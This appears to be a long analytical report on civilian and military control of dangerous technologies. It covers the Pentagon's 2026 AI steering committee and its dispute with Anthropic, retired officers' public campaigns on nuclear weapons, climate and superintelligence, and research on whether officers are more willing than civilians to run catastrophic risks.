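- to write a policy for testing and adopting advanced AI and reducing its risks, including systems that approach or achieve AGI;
- to forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, such as AI agents and new kinds of chip;
- to assess whether rival countries are pursuing AGI, and how to defend against their use of it;
- to work out how the department can adopt such AI while keeping "to the extent practical, appropriate human decision making", and whether people could override it.

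The words "to the extent practical" would let the committee conclude that in some missions a human decision takes too long. The text also covers enemies and misuse in much more detail than AI that escapes its owners' control, which it addresses mainly through the point about overriding. In a survey published in September 2026, dozens of current and former officials put the chance that humans lose control of AI at 10 per cent or more (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*). Nearly half of the respondents work or have worked in the Defense Department. People worried about AI may have been more likely to respond, so the survey is a poor guide to opinion across the department.

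The Pentagon had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, and the committee must meet at least every three months. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that it existed or had met, and none appears to have emerged since. The department does not have to announce the committee's creation or its meetings, so both may have happened without public notice. Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth in March to have officials brief Senate staff on the committee within 60 days.

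Even if the Pentagon kept to the deadline, the committee may meet only three or four times before the deputy secretary's report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027. It has no staff or money of its own and cannot block a system. Basumallik and colleagues think its busy members may send subordinates, who would write a report that satisfies Congress and leave the hard disagreements for later. After the report, the committee continues until 31 December 2027 with nothing further to deliver. But the law requires the deputy secretary to publish the unclassified part of the report, so outsiders can judge how seriously the members took the work.

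Section 1533 of the same act deals with AI already in use. It orders a team under the chief AI officer to write a standard method for assessing models by June 2027, and to assess every major system by January 2028. Companies release new models several times a year, so the Pentagon may have replaced many of the models by then. The act counts a system as major only if it has at least 500 users a year in the department. A planning tool with 50 users at a nuclear headquarters would not count as major, though a mistake in it could do far more harm than a mistake in an office assistant.

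### The office that oversees responsible AI

The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020. In 2022 it published a plan of 64 tasks for applying them, under the name Responsible AI. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which succeeded the centre General Shanahan once directed, oversees the plan. On 14 October 2026 Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported on the plan's progress.

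*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten posts for responsible AI by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks were still incomplete in April. A working council where the services are supposed to resolve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI.

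Bot Mutiny, an unsigned news site, quotes further passages of the report. During the gap, officials from four parts of the department had run into problems that "would have benefited from collaboration". Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating their share of the plan. The council has since met, but GAO warned that it could lapse again because it has no charter. The AI office said it was unlikely to fill the empty posts during its reorganisation. The department nonetheless accepted GAO's recommendations to write a charter and deal with the staffing.

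The office has also lost rank. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* says that the chief AI officer reported to the deputy defence secretary until August 2025 and now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose main job is developing new technology. The under secretary also sits on the steering committee, so the chief AI officer will have to disagree with his own boss there if he thinks a system is not ready.

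These findings concern staffing and paperwork, and they don't show that any weapon is unsafe. GAO examined only ten of the 378 AI uses that the department reported, one in each of ten organisations. But two answers to its survey suggest practical problems. An Air Force respondent said that companies' models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms, and a Marine Corps respondent said that the tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Oliverio that responsible AI should be treated as the same thing as AI that works in operations. If he is right, commanders have as much reason as ethicists to want the seven posts filled.

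### What "super intelligence" changed

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new term covers whatever American law already defines as AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The order exempted existing rules, contracts and grants. It gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new legal definition for Congress to consider.

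The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November. Its programmes and partnerships were to continue "uninterrupted", according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Vincent points out that only Congress can change existing AI law, so the office keeps its duties under section 1535.

The public lost some information about who holds senior posts. The office's new website names only its head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy. An anonymous source told Vincent that Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer ran the Maven programme and that several other senior posts were vacant. Pentagon spokespeople would not say who was in charge of Maven.

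The new name may also cause confusion about the danger. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses people at almost everything. If the Pentagon applies the word to every chatbot and image classifier, its officials will have no plain term for the systems that the steering committee is supposed to prepare for. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. Trump said that month that the technology "might be too super" at times and that the country had to be a little careful.

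### Anthropic's two limits

The hardest-fought dispute of the year was between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had worked for the Pentagon since 2025, including on classified networks, but did not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that put speed first. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of AI that does not reliably do what people intend. According to GAO, the strategy also redefined responsible AI to require models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow any lawful use of Claude.

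Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the government, not companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He argued that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets with no person involved, but he did not rule out autonomous weapons permanently. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can lawfully buy scattered data about people's movements and habits, and AI can now assemble it into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

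The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in doing either. It said mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, and that it did not want weapons that operated without human involvement. It objected to letting a company dictate how the armed forces used a product they had bought. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. That label restricts the use of the company's products in defence work. The laws behind it are meant for suppliers through which an enemy could spy on or sabotage government systems.

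Anthropic and the Pentagon largely agreed on what the Pentagon should do in 2026 but disagreed sharply on who could change the rules later. Directive 3000.09 permits a fully autonomous weapon that passes review, and a defence secretary can rewrite the directive. A contract allowing any lawful use would therefore have let the Pentagon adopt uses in 2027 that it had disclaimed in 2026, whereas Anthropic's terms would have bound the Pentagon until the company agreed to change them.

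OpenAI, a rival company, announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the designation. The agreement allowed all lawful uses but barred OpenAI's models from directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said the agreement locked in those policies as they stood at the time. But the 2023 directive requires "appropriate" human judgement, a standard that a weapon can meet even if no one approves its targets.

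The Pentagon has a serious democratic argument. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and a company that can refuse one use today could refuse another in the middle of a war. Similarly, missile manufacturers don't get to choose targets. But the people who train a model often know best where it fails, and the Pentagon had agreed to work with Anthropic while the limits were in place. If it no longer liked the terms, it could have ended the contract and bought from another company. That would have upheld democratic control without punishing Anthropic. The designation gave every other supplier a reason not to disclose its own models' weaknesses.

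### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in March and had to bring two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures that month while the case continued. In August the court found that the designation before it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

The other case went to a federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the designation and upheld it two to one on 25 September. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

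Both decisions can be right, because the courts applied different laws. The Californian court considered why the government had acted, while the appeals majority considered the risk the government cited. But the majority's reasoning is hard to limit to Anthropic, because any company that trains a model can influence it by retraining, updating or withdrawing it. That includes the companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

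A more direct way to reduce the risk is to depend less on any one company. Basumallik and colleagues note that a presidential memorandum in June gave Hegseth 120 days to change the buying rules so that the department could quickly adopt the best models from several suppliers. A single company could then no longer disable a military system by pulling out, but its refusal would also do little to prevent a dangerous use.

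Anthropic continued to deal with the White House despite the quarrel. Four days after the appeals ruling, Trump posted online a copy of the "super intelligence" order with the signatures of Amodei and five other technology executives.

### What serving officers said

Civilians, chiefly Hegseth and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued the government's side of the dispute in public. Serving officers spoke about AI mostly as its users. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, confirmed that his forces were using AI to sort through data in the war with Iran, and said people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Retired officers submitted a court brief in the litigation.

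Cooper's assurance came close to what Anthropic wanted for weapons, but he was describing how his own command worked. Another commander could work differently without violating directive 3000.09.

The chiefs' reticence fits General Caine's view that officers should leave "should we do this?" to others. Civilians should decide whether to accept a supplier's conditions. But Amodei also said that current models are not reliable enough to choose targets alone, a technical claim that officers are well placed to test. The vice chairman has to make much the same judgment whenever an autonomous weapon comes up for review. Nobody seems to have asked him in public whether Amodei was right. Congress could ask him when the committee he co-chairs reports in January.

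### Three parties instead of two

When civilians and officers argued over custody of the atomic bomb in the 1940s, the government owned the bomb, the laboratories and the factories. With advanced AI, a private company makes the central component and shares control of it.

| Decision | Civilian officials | Officers | The company |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to train and update the model | Can set conditions when they buy it | Can ask for features | Decides |
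| Whether to buy it, and on what terms | Decide, with money from Congress | Advise on what they need | Can refuse to sell |
| Whether to approve an autonomous weapon | Three under secretaries review it; the deputy secretary can waive the review | The vice chairman reviews it | Has no formal vote |
| How to use it in an operation | Give the orders | Plan and carry them out | Has only the limits that its contract or its technology allows |

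Physical possession also gives the military less control over an AI model than it did over the bomb. Until the early 1950s, officers without a nuclear capsule knew exactly what they lacked, and once they had one, the civilian commission could not change how it worked. The Pentagon can keep a model on its own classified computers and still not know how the company trained it or why it behaves differently after an update. The Air Force respondent made roughly this complaint to GAO.

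A company with a say in how the military uses its AI could lower the danger by refusing something reckless that civilians and officers have both accepted. It could raise the danger by withdrawing a system that troops depend on, or by hiding a fault to protect its sales. There is no public evidence that, since its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon has used AI in either of the ways the company tried to rule out. But the dispute removed one restraint while most posts were empty in the office responsible for another, so the risk has probably grown somewhat.

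Congress could decide the question itself, instead of the company or the Pentagon, by writing limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance into law. Drafts of the 2027 defence act include provisions on autonomous weapons policy, according to Basumallik and colleagues. A statute would leave the decision with elected civilians, where the Pentagon says it belongs. It would also bind every supplier and every later defence secretary, which Anthropic's contract could not have done.

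## Retired generals and admirals as public advocates

Serving officers seldom say publicly whether their country should have a dangerous weapon or technology. Retired officers are freer to do so, and some have campaigned on nuclear weapons, climate change and AI. They can no longer give orders and don't have access to as much classified information, so their influence depends on whether people think a military career taught them something relevant.

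### Butler, Goodpaster and the 1996 statements

On 4 December 1996 two retired American generals, Lee Butler and Andrew Goodpaster, called for the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons. Butler, who had cut the target list in Omaha, led Strategic Command until 1994, and Goodpaster commanded NATO's forces from 1969 to 1974. The next day about 60 retired generals and admirals from 17 countries published a similar statement. *The Future of Nuclear Deterrence* (1997), the record of a Senate Governmental Affairs Committee hearing held ten weeks later, reprints both texts and lists the signatories, including 18 Americans and 18 Russians. Two more former NATO commanders signed, as did Boris Gromov, who had led the Soviet 40th Army in Afghanistan.

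The larger group wanted the United States and Russia to cut their arsenals to between 1,000 and 1,500 warheads each, and possibly lower. They also wanted every nuclear state to take its weapons off alert gradually and accept complete elimination as its policy goal. They proposed no timetable because they knew the nuclear powers would not agree to one.

In *Statement by US General Butler 12/4/96*, Butler (1996) described a "long and arduous intellectual journey" from staunch advocate of nuclear deterrence to public advocate of abolition. In 27 years of nuclear work he had certified hundreds of crews, approved thousands of targets and investigated a distressing number of accidents. He felt this gave him "a special obligation" to speak. His experience directly supported his warnings about accidents, "grotesquely destructive" war plans and how little time a president would have to decide. It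 gave less support to his political forecasts, such as his doubt that countries without nuclear weapons would long tolerate the others' monopoly.

Goodpaster was more cautious. He told the senators that eliminating every weapon was "still well beyond our grasp", and that the United States had to keep an effective arsenal as long as other countries had nuclear weapons or could make them. He mentioned 100 to 200 weapons per country as a possible intermediate level, and wanted to wait until countries reached it before deciding whether to go to zero. The generals' joint statement accommodated both views by making elimination the ultimate objective while conceding that nobody could say whether it would be feasible.

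Richard Perle, a Pentagon official under President Reagan, attacked the whole idea at the same hearing. He argued that no inspector could find a hidden warhead in a country the size of Russia, so every state that could cheat would do so and the United States would end up disarming alone. He also objected to the signatories' claim to "intimate and perhaps unique knowledge" of their countries' security, because he thought they were using their rank to add weight to political judgements. He pointed out that Gromov and another Russian signatory held senior posts on committees of the Russian parliament, which had still not approved START II, a treaty to cut both countries' long-range weapons.

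But Perle also called the war plan that Butler had inherited "ludicrous", so the two men agreed on the subject Butler knew best. They disagreed about whether governments would cheat on a ban, and Butler's career in bombers and missile silos was less help in judging that.

Any effect on policy beyond the hearing itself is hard to find. In March 1997 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed at Helsinki to seek a limit of 2,000 to 2,500 long-range warheads each, and Butler later cited this as progress, according to Arms Control Today. But Walter Slocombe, the Pentagon's head of policy, had already told the February hearing that the administration was ready to negotiate further cuts once START II took effect. He accepted abolition only as an ultimate aspiration. The two governments never completed the treaty they discussed at Helsinki.

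### The climate report of 2007

In April 2007 eleven retired three- and four-star officers published a report on climate change through CNA, a non-profit research organisation. General Gordon Sullivan, a former army chief of staff, chaired the group, which included former heads of American forces in the Pacific and the Middle East. They called climate change a "threat multiplier" (CNA, 2007), meaning that it worsens the food shortages, migration and weak government that already lead to conflict.

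The officers made five recommendations. They wanted the government to:

- include climate change in its security and defence strategies;
- help to stabilise the climate, including by setting long-term targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions;
- help poorer countries to cope with the effects;
- make the armed forces use energy more efficiently;
- assess the risk to military bases from rising seas and extreme weather.

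Their main argument from experience was about risk. "We never have 100 percent certainty," Sullivan said in the report, warning that a commander who waits for it will meet disaster on the battlefield. In *Testimony Before the U.S. House of Representatives* (2007), he added that he had joined the board as a sceptic and changed his mind after hearing from scientists, business leaders and officials.

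Sullivan's comparison is a good reason to prepare for a danger that is likely but uncertain. It doesn't establish how much a country should pay to reduce the danger, and generals know no more than other people about the cost of cutting emissions. The board's most relevant experience was with flooded bases and with fuel convoys, on which soldiers were dying in Iraq at the time.

Of the four interventions, this one has the most traceable effect. The 2008 defence act required the Pentagon to consider how climate change would affect its "facilities, capabilities and missions", and to cover the subject in its next major strategy review (CNAS, *Promoting the Dialogue*, 2010). The board had asked for almost exactly this. Sherri Goodman, the former Pentagon official who founded the board, described the request and the law together when she testified to Congress (*Testimony of Sherri Goodman*, 2021).

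She had an interest in the board's reputation, but the timing fits her account. The House approved the provision in May 2007 (Siegel, 2007, *Defense bill climate change language*), about a month after the report came out. However, two senators had introduced a bill in March to have the intelligence agencies assess the security effects of climate change, so the officers probably strengthened a proposal that already had supporters.

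The change lasted through several administrations. Scientific American reported that senior defence officials in President Trump's first term still treated climate change as a threat multiplier. But in March 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that his department "does not do climate change crap", as quoted in Reuters' *Democratic lawmakers slam Pentagon for scrapping climate studies*. The January 2026 defence strategy left the subject out, according to CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*.

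When the board published an update in 2014, The Washington Times (2014) complained that a climate group had paid for the research and that some of the officers worked for companies that stood to profit from climate policy. Not all of the officers' business ties favoured the board's conclusions, since Sullivan's 2007 biography lists him as a director of Shell Oil. But readers who trust retired officers because they seem disinterested need to know who employs them now.

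### Mullen's signature on the superintelligence statement

In October 2025, Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs from 2007 to 2011, signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, organised the statement. The signatories wanted the ban to stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in", as quoted by CyberScoop. Other signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, President Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

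The short statement made no argument from military experience. Mullen had left office more than a decade before the current AI systems appeared, whereas General Jack Shanahan, who has warned about AI in nuclear command, ran military AI programmes. Mullen's experience is more relevant to a common objection to a ban, that the United States would lose a race with China, because a former chairman has spent years thinking about what happens when a rival gets ahead. His signature suggests that he did not find the objection decisive, but people could not judge his reasoning from a signature alone.

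In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal department for AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill goes further than the statement, which would allow development to resume under certain conditions. No public evidence connects Mullen with the bill.

### The court brief for Anthropic

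In March 2026, 22 former senior defence officials and officers asked a federal court in San Francisco to block the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The group included civilians who had served as secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force. According to Newsday, the retired officers included General Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, and Admiral Thad Allen, who had led the Coast Guard.

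The signatories accused Hegseth of using national security powers for "retribution against a private company that has displeased the leadership". *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) summarises their further arguments that government actions without a legal basis weaken a military that depends on the rule of law, and that the designation would deter companies whose technology the forces need. They also warned that suddenly restricting a product already built into military systems could endanger troops during operations.

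The signatories' experience counted most on that last point. Judges know the law on retaliation better than admirals do, but they have little idea what happens to a headquarters when it loses a tool in the middle of a war.

The San Francisco court ruled for Anthropic, as the former officials had asked. Microsoft, free-speech groups and nearly 50 employees of Google and OpenAI had also filed briefs on the company's side, so it is unclear from the outcome how much the former officials' support mattered.

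### Do people listen to military messengers?

Unlike these four cases, experiments can isolate the effect of military leaders' views on public support. In a survey reported in *Listening to the Generals* (2013), James Golby, Kyle Dropp and Peter Feaver told some Americans what senior military leaders thought of a proposed intervention abroad. Support fell by 7 percentage points when people were told that the leaders opposed the intervention, and rose by 3 points when they were told that the leaders favoured it.

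These effects are modest, but a few points can matter when opinion is closely divided. Military opposition may have had a larger effect because people expect generals to favour using force. If so, a former head of Strategic Command who wants to abolish nuclear weapons should be unusually persuasive. However, the experiment tested views attributed to military leaders as a group, and a petition from a few dozen retired officers may be less persuasive.

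In 2010, Teresa Myers and colleagues randomly assigned 1,127 Americans to read one of three news articles, which presented climate change as a danger to the environment, public health or national security. The health article was the most likely to produce feelings associated with support for action. The security article may have backfired by angering people who already doubted climate change. The researchers varied how the articles presented climate change but not who was speaking, so a general might have got a better response. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that conservatives will accept climate policy once someone describes it as a matter of defence.

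### Knowledge or borrowed authority?

The best argument for letting retired officers campaign is that they know things other citizens don't. The nuclear war plan was secret from almost everyone outside the military, so few civilians could have described its flaws as Butler did. Retired officers also have the same right as any other citizen to sign a petition.

Critics answer that people listen to a retired general partly out of respect for the armed forces, which are supposed to be neutral. In 2016 one retired general spoke at the Democratic convention and another at the Republican one. General Martin Dempsey, who had succeeded Mullen as chairman, wrote to *The Washington Post* that they had made life more complicated for serving officers. A president who sees retired generals campaign may wonder which party the current chiefs favour. He may then promote officers for loyalty or keep the chiefs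 out of important meetings, which would deprive him of advice he needs in a nuclear crisis.

This damage is difficult to measure. Gallup found that the share of Americans with high confidence in the military fell from 72 per cent in 2020 to 60 per cent in 2023, but those years also included the chaotic withdrawal from Afghanistan. Mullen himself criticised retired officers who took partisan roles in 2016. None of the four interventions endorsed a candidate, so they were probably less risky than speeches at a party convention.

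Campaigns by retired officers can also mislead people about what the military thinks. The 18 Americans who signed the 1996 statement were a tiny fraction of the country's retired generals and admirals. In 2015 three dozen retired American generals and admirals signed an open letter supporting the nuclear agreement with Iran, and nearly 200 others soon signed one urging Congress to reject it. Anyone who read only one letter would have thought military opinion was much more united than it was.

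In *Boundaries*, the law professor Brenner Fissell (2026) proposes a rule for serving officers that helps sort these cases. He thinks it is useless to tell senior officers to stay out of politics, because almost every decision at their level involves a choice between competing aims. He would instead let them advise on political questions but advocate a position only on purely technical ones.

Fissell gives two main reasons for the restriction. The armed forces run on command and hierarchy, so their leaders may bring habits of mind that do not suit a democracy, and public admiration for them can distort a debate. He weighs these reasons against officers' expertise and the fact that military policy puts soldiers' lives at risk, and arrives at one exception. Officers may advocate a political position that advances liberal or democratic values, provided they give reasons others can check and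 do not simply rely on their rank. He compares such advocacy to an admission against interest, which people tend to believe because the speaker has nothing to gain from it.

Fissell's rule fits retired officers imperfectly, because they no longer speak for an institution inside the government but the public still admires them. If the rule applied to them, the Anthropic brief would pass most easily, because its signatories defended the rule of law and gave reasons that a judge could examine. The climate board's advice on bases and fuel would count as technical, but its call for emissions targets would not. The 1996 signatories argued against what people expect soldiers to want, but they relied on their "unique knowledge" in a way that Fissell discourages. Mullen's signature is the hardest to defend by this standard, because he gave readers little except his name, even though the statement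 asked for public consent.

Disclosure would deal with much of the problem without silencing anyone. Retired officers could state which of their claims come from experience, when that experience ended and who pays them now.

### Why officers wait until they retire

Serving officers have to carry out policies even if they dislike them, and campaigning publicly against a policy would undermine the civilians who chose it. Military law also forbids them to use contemptuous words about the president. Retirement removes most of these limits, but many retired officers remain subject to military law and so still face some risk. In November 2025 the Pentagon opened a review of Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain, over his part in the lawmakers' video about illegal orders.

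An officer who speaks out after retiring did not necessarily hide his opinion while serving. Sullivan learned about climate change after leaving the army, and Mullen retired long before superintelligence became a practical concern. Goodpaster told the Senate that nuclear weapons had been indispensable to NATO's success in the Cold War. He wanted far fewer of them in 1996 because the Cold War was over.

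Butler's case raises harder questions about the advice presidents receive. He had known about the accidents and the war plans for years, and had struggled with what he called "profound moral dilemmas" while advising the president on using the weapons. He said he left the service in 1994 confident that the government would keep moving towards eliminating nuclear weapons, and spoke out when it seemed to lose interest. He had acted on some of his doubts while in command, by cutting the target list. But he did not say in his speech whether he ever told a president that deterrence itself might be a mistake.

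If he did, the public spent years believing its nuclear commanders were more confident than they were, and if he did not, presidents did not hear the doubts of the officer who knew the plan best. Civilians could reduce that second problem by asking every departing head of Strategic Command, in a classified interview, which parts of the plan they would criticise if they were free to speak. The new commander could then respond while the president still had time to change the plan.

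## Are officers more willing than civilians to run catastrophic risks?

Individual officers have differed. General LeMay pressed Kennedy to bomb Cuba in 1962, but General Ridgway argued against war in Indochina in 1954. Studies of many decisions suggest that American officers have been no more eager than civilians to start a war, but have tended to want more force than civilians do once one begins. Outside the United States, countries with weak civilian control of the military have started more conflicts, though researchers disagree about why.

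### Advice in American crises

Richard Betts's *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), the classic study, compares what senior officers recommended with what leading civilians wanted. It covers 20 decisions about whether to intervene abroad and ten about whether to escalate, including decisions on Korea, Berlin, Cuba and Vietnam. Officers were seldom more eager than civilians to intervene, but once American forces were committed, they usually wanted to hit harder and sooner.

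Betts also found that military advice was most influential when it opposed using force. A president who goes to war over the generals' objections will be blamed if it goes badly, whereas turning down generals who want to fight is politically safer. Friend and Weiner found a different pattern in peacetime nuclear policy, where civilians gave way to officers who wanted to keep weapons and options.

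Betts had to judge from incomplete records who was more aggressive in each case, and the services often disagreed among themselves. He also counted only crises in which senior policymakers considered sending Americans into combat, so his figures leave out ideas that officers or civilians rejected earlier.

David Petraeus, an army officer who later commanded American forces in Iraq, extended the comparison to cases since 1973 in *Military Influence And the Post-Vietnam Use of Force* (1989). He concluded that the military's voice was "neither the most bellicose nor the most commanding". Senior officers had much more influence over how to use force than over whether to use it. In his doctoral thesis two years earlier, *The Lessons of Vietnam*, he had traced some of this caution to the frustrations of that war, which he expected to influence senior officers for a long time. If he was right, officers'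 caution depends partly on which war they remember, and it could fade as a generation retires.

*Informing the Leader* (Schub 2022), a newer study of 5,400 texts from American Cold War crises, suggests that officers and diplomats differ more in what they tell a president than in how warlike they are. Using a scale like Betts's, Schub found that Pentagon civilians took the more aggressive position in 30 per cent of crises and State Department officials in 25 per cent, with no real difference in the rest. He left out uniformed officers because their motives are more mixed, so this comparison does not show whether officers were more aggressive than diplomats.

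Schub included the Joint Chiefs when he measured what advisers talked about and how sure they sounded. He counted words such as "possibility" and "unpredictable", and found that State Department officials expressed about 18 per cent more uncertainty than the Pentagon's civilians and officers. This is partly because diplomats talk more about an enemy's politics, which are harder to observe than its forces. After North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, defence officials compared air strikes with mining harbours, while diplomats considered how the Soviet Union would react.

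Counting words is a crude way to measure doubt, but the result points to a danger that a tally of hawks and doves would miss. A general with no special wish for war may still make it sound safer than it is, because he is describing the part of the problem he sees most clearly. In a nuclear crisis, the most important unknown is usually what the other leader will do next.

It might still be right to follow officers' advice if it led to better results. Tier (2021) tested this in a doctoral dissertation on 44 American decisions about whether to use force, from the Berlin airlift to the campaign against Islamic State, 32 of which came from lists that Peter Feaver had built partly on Betts's work. Tier expected operations to succeed more often when the military got the decision it preferred, but found that they did not. However, he measured only military success, and an operation can succeed militarily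 even if it created a serious risk of nuclear war.

### Veterans in government

Gelpi and Feaver (2002), in *Speak softly and carry a big stick?*, tested whether the share of veterans among American politicians was related to how the United States behaved in international disputes between 1816 and 1992. When veterans made up a larger share of Congress and the cabinet, the country was less likely to start a dispute that involved military threats or force. But once a dispute had begun, a larger share of veterans was associated with a higher level of force.

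Surveys of promising mid-career officers, influential civilians and the general public in 1998 and 1999 gave a similar picture. *Hagel and the Veteran Effect* (Feaver and Gelpi, 2013) reports that civilians who had never served were five times as likely as officers to call meeting humanitarian needs abroad a "very important" task for the military. These civilians were also far more likely to want limits on how the armed forces fought, to reduce the risk of escalation. Officers and veterans preferred to use force rarely but decisively.

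Gelpi and Feaver still found the historical pattern after allowing for the usual causes of conflict. But the share of veterans in government changes slowly, rising after big wars and falling as generations die, so other changes over the same decades could explain some of the pattern. Gelpi and Feaver also accept that they cannot tell from their evidence whether officers or civilians are right about when to fight.

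The survey has a more serious limitation when applied to existential threats. Andrew Bacevich, a retired army officer and historian, pointed out in a review for the Independent Institute that the gap between soldiers and civilians was widest when vital national interests were not at stake. An officer reluctant to send troops to a distant civil war may not hesitate to defend Taiwan or a NATO ally, and a war over either could turn nuclear.

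Veterans are also a poor substitute for serving generals. Many of the veterans in Congress served a few years as young men and then spent decades in politics, while a general has spent a whole career in the organisation whose plans he is recommending. Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam studied more than 2,500 national leaders who held office between 1875 and 2004, and found that those who had served in the military but never seen combat were the most likely to start armed conflicts. This supports the old belief that officers are cautious because they know what war is like, but only for those who have seen combat, and nobody has experienced a nuclear exchange.

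### Countries where civilians have less control

American officers may be cautious because civilians are watching them. A general who recommends a war that goes badly can lose his job, and this may make him careful whatever he privately thinks. Sechser (2004), in *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?*, compared countries and found that states under military rule were significantly more likely to start conflicts, while states with strong civilian control were less likely to do so. This is the opposite of what we would expect if officers were naturally cautious.

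This finding is compatible with Betts's, because all the officers Betts studied worked under strong civilian control. A commander acting on the advance permission Eisenhower gave to use nuclear weapons would have had no civilian watching him, so evidence about how generals behave with a president is a weak guide to how they would behave alone.

Kim (2016), in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, however, argues that a neighbour's claim on a country's territory makes war more likely and also makes the army large, united and politically powerful. Military rule and frequent fighting would then occur together even if the generals had not caused the fighting. When Kim accounted for these territorial rivalries, the link between military dictatorship and starting conflicts disappeared.

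Pakistan shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Its army has dominated politics and fought India repeatedly, and the dispute over Kashmir helps explain both.

Kim's study weakens the claim that military rule itself causes conflict, but because it compares kinds of dictatorship, it does not overturn Sechser's broader finding that strong civilian control goes with fewer conflicts. Kim also found that the most belligerent governments were dictatorships in which one civilian held personal power. If that is right, replacing a general with a civilian nobody can restrain may make a country more dangerous.

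### Sagan's theory of military organisations

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, focuses more on the organisations that train and promote officers than on the officers' characters. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and a 1994 article, *The Perils of Proliferation*, he argued that military organisations have habits that make nuclear war more likely unless civilians restrain them.

Militaries tend to prefer the offensive. Attacking lets an army follow its own plan and make the enemy react, rather than wait and have to improvise. Offensive plans also tend to justify larger forces and more independence from civilians, and most organisations want to be larger and more independent.

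Sagan also thought officers were more inclined towards preventive war, which means attacking an enemy before it grows stronger. Officers spend their careers preparing for war, so they are more likely to think it is coming anyway, in which case fighting early makes sense. Their training also focuses on defeating the enemy, and much less on what would happen afterwards to allies, public opinion or the defeated country.

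There is good evidence from the early Cold War that officers were more willing than civilians to run catastrophic risks. In 1950 the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites in a week if ordered to. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider whether to provoke a war before the Soviet Union had built up its stock of hydrogen bombs. Eisenhower formally rejected preventive war later that year.

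But officers did not all agree, and Ridgway condemned the 1954 proposal. Some civilians also shared Anderson's view. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a public speech in 1950 that the United States should be willing to start a war to secure peace, and the government disowned the remark. A better test of Sagan's theory would count how many officers and civilians with the same information supported preventive war, but no such count exists.

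His argument about accidents rests on firmer evidence. Nuclear forces have many parts that interact in ways nobody fully understands, and a fault can spread before anyone can stop it. Routines make this worse because people keep following them when circumstances change. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force put nuclear warheads on several missiles at Vandenberg, its test base in California. On 26 October it went ahead with a scheduled test launch of another missile from there. Soviet observers who knew about the warheads could have mistaken the test for the start of an attack.

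Two days later a radar station in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Operators had been running a training tape that simulated an attack when a real satellite appeared on their screens. Officers at air defence headquarters received the warning and learned it was false only when nothing exploded.

Sagan found that organisations often fail to learn from such mistakes. Reporting a near miss can ruin the career of the person who reports it and embarrass the commander, so people have reason to call it a minor fault or to record that the safeguards worked. Outsiders cannot correct the record because secrecy keeps them from seeing it. Even careful officers who believe the reports they receive may therefore run risks they would never knowingly have accepted.

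Hospitals, airlines and civilian nuclear laboratories have similar motives to hide mistakes, so this part of the theory applies to large organisations in general. The armed forces differ mainly in what they operate and how little outsiders can see.

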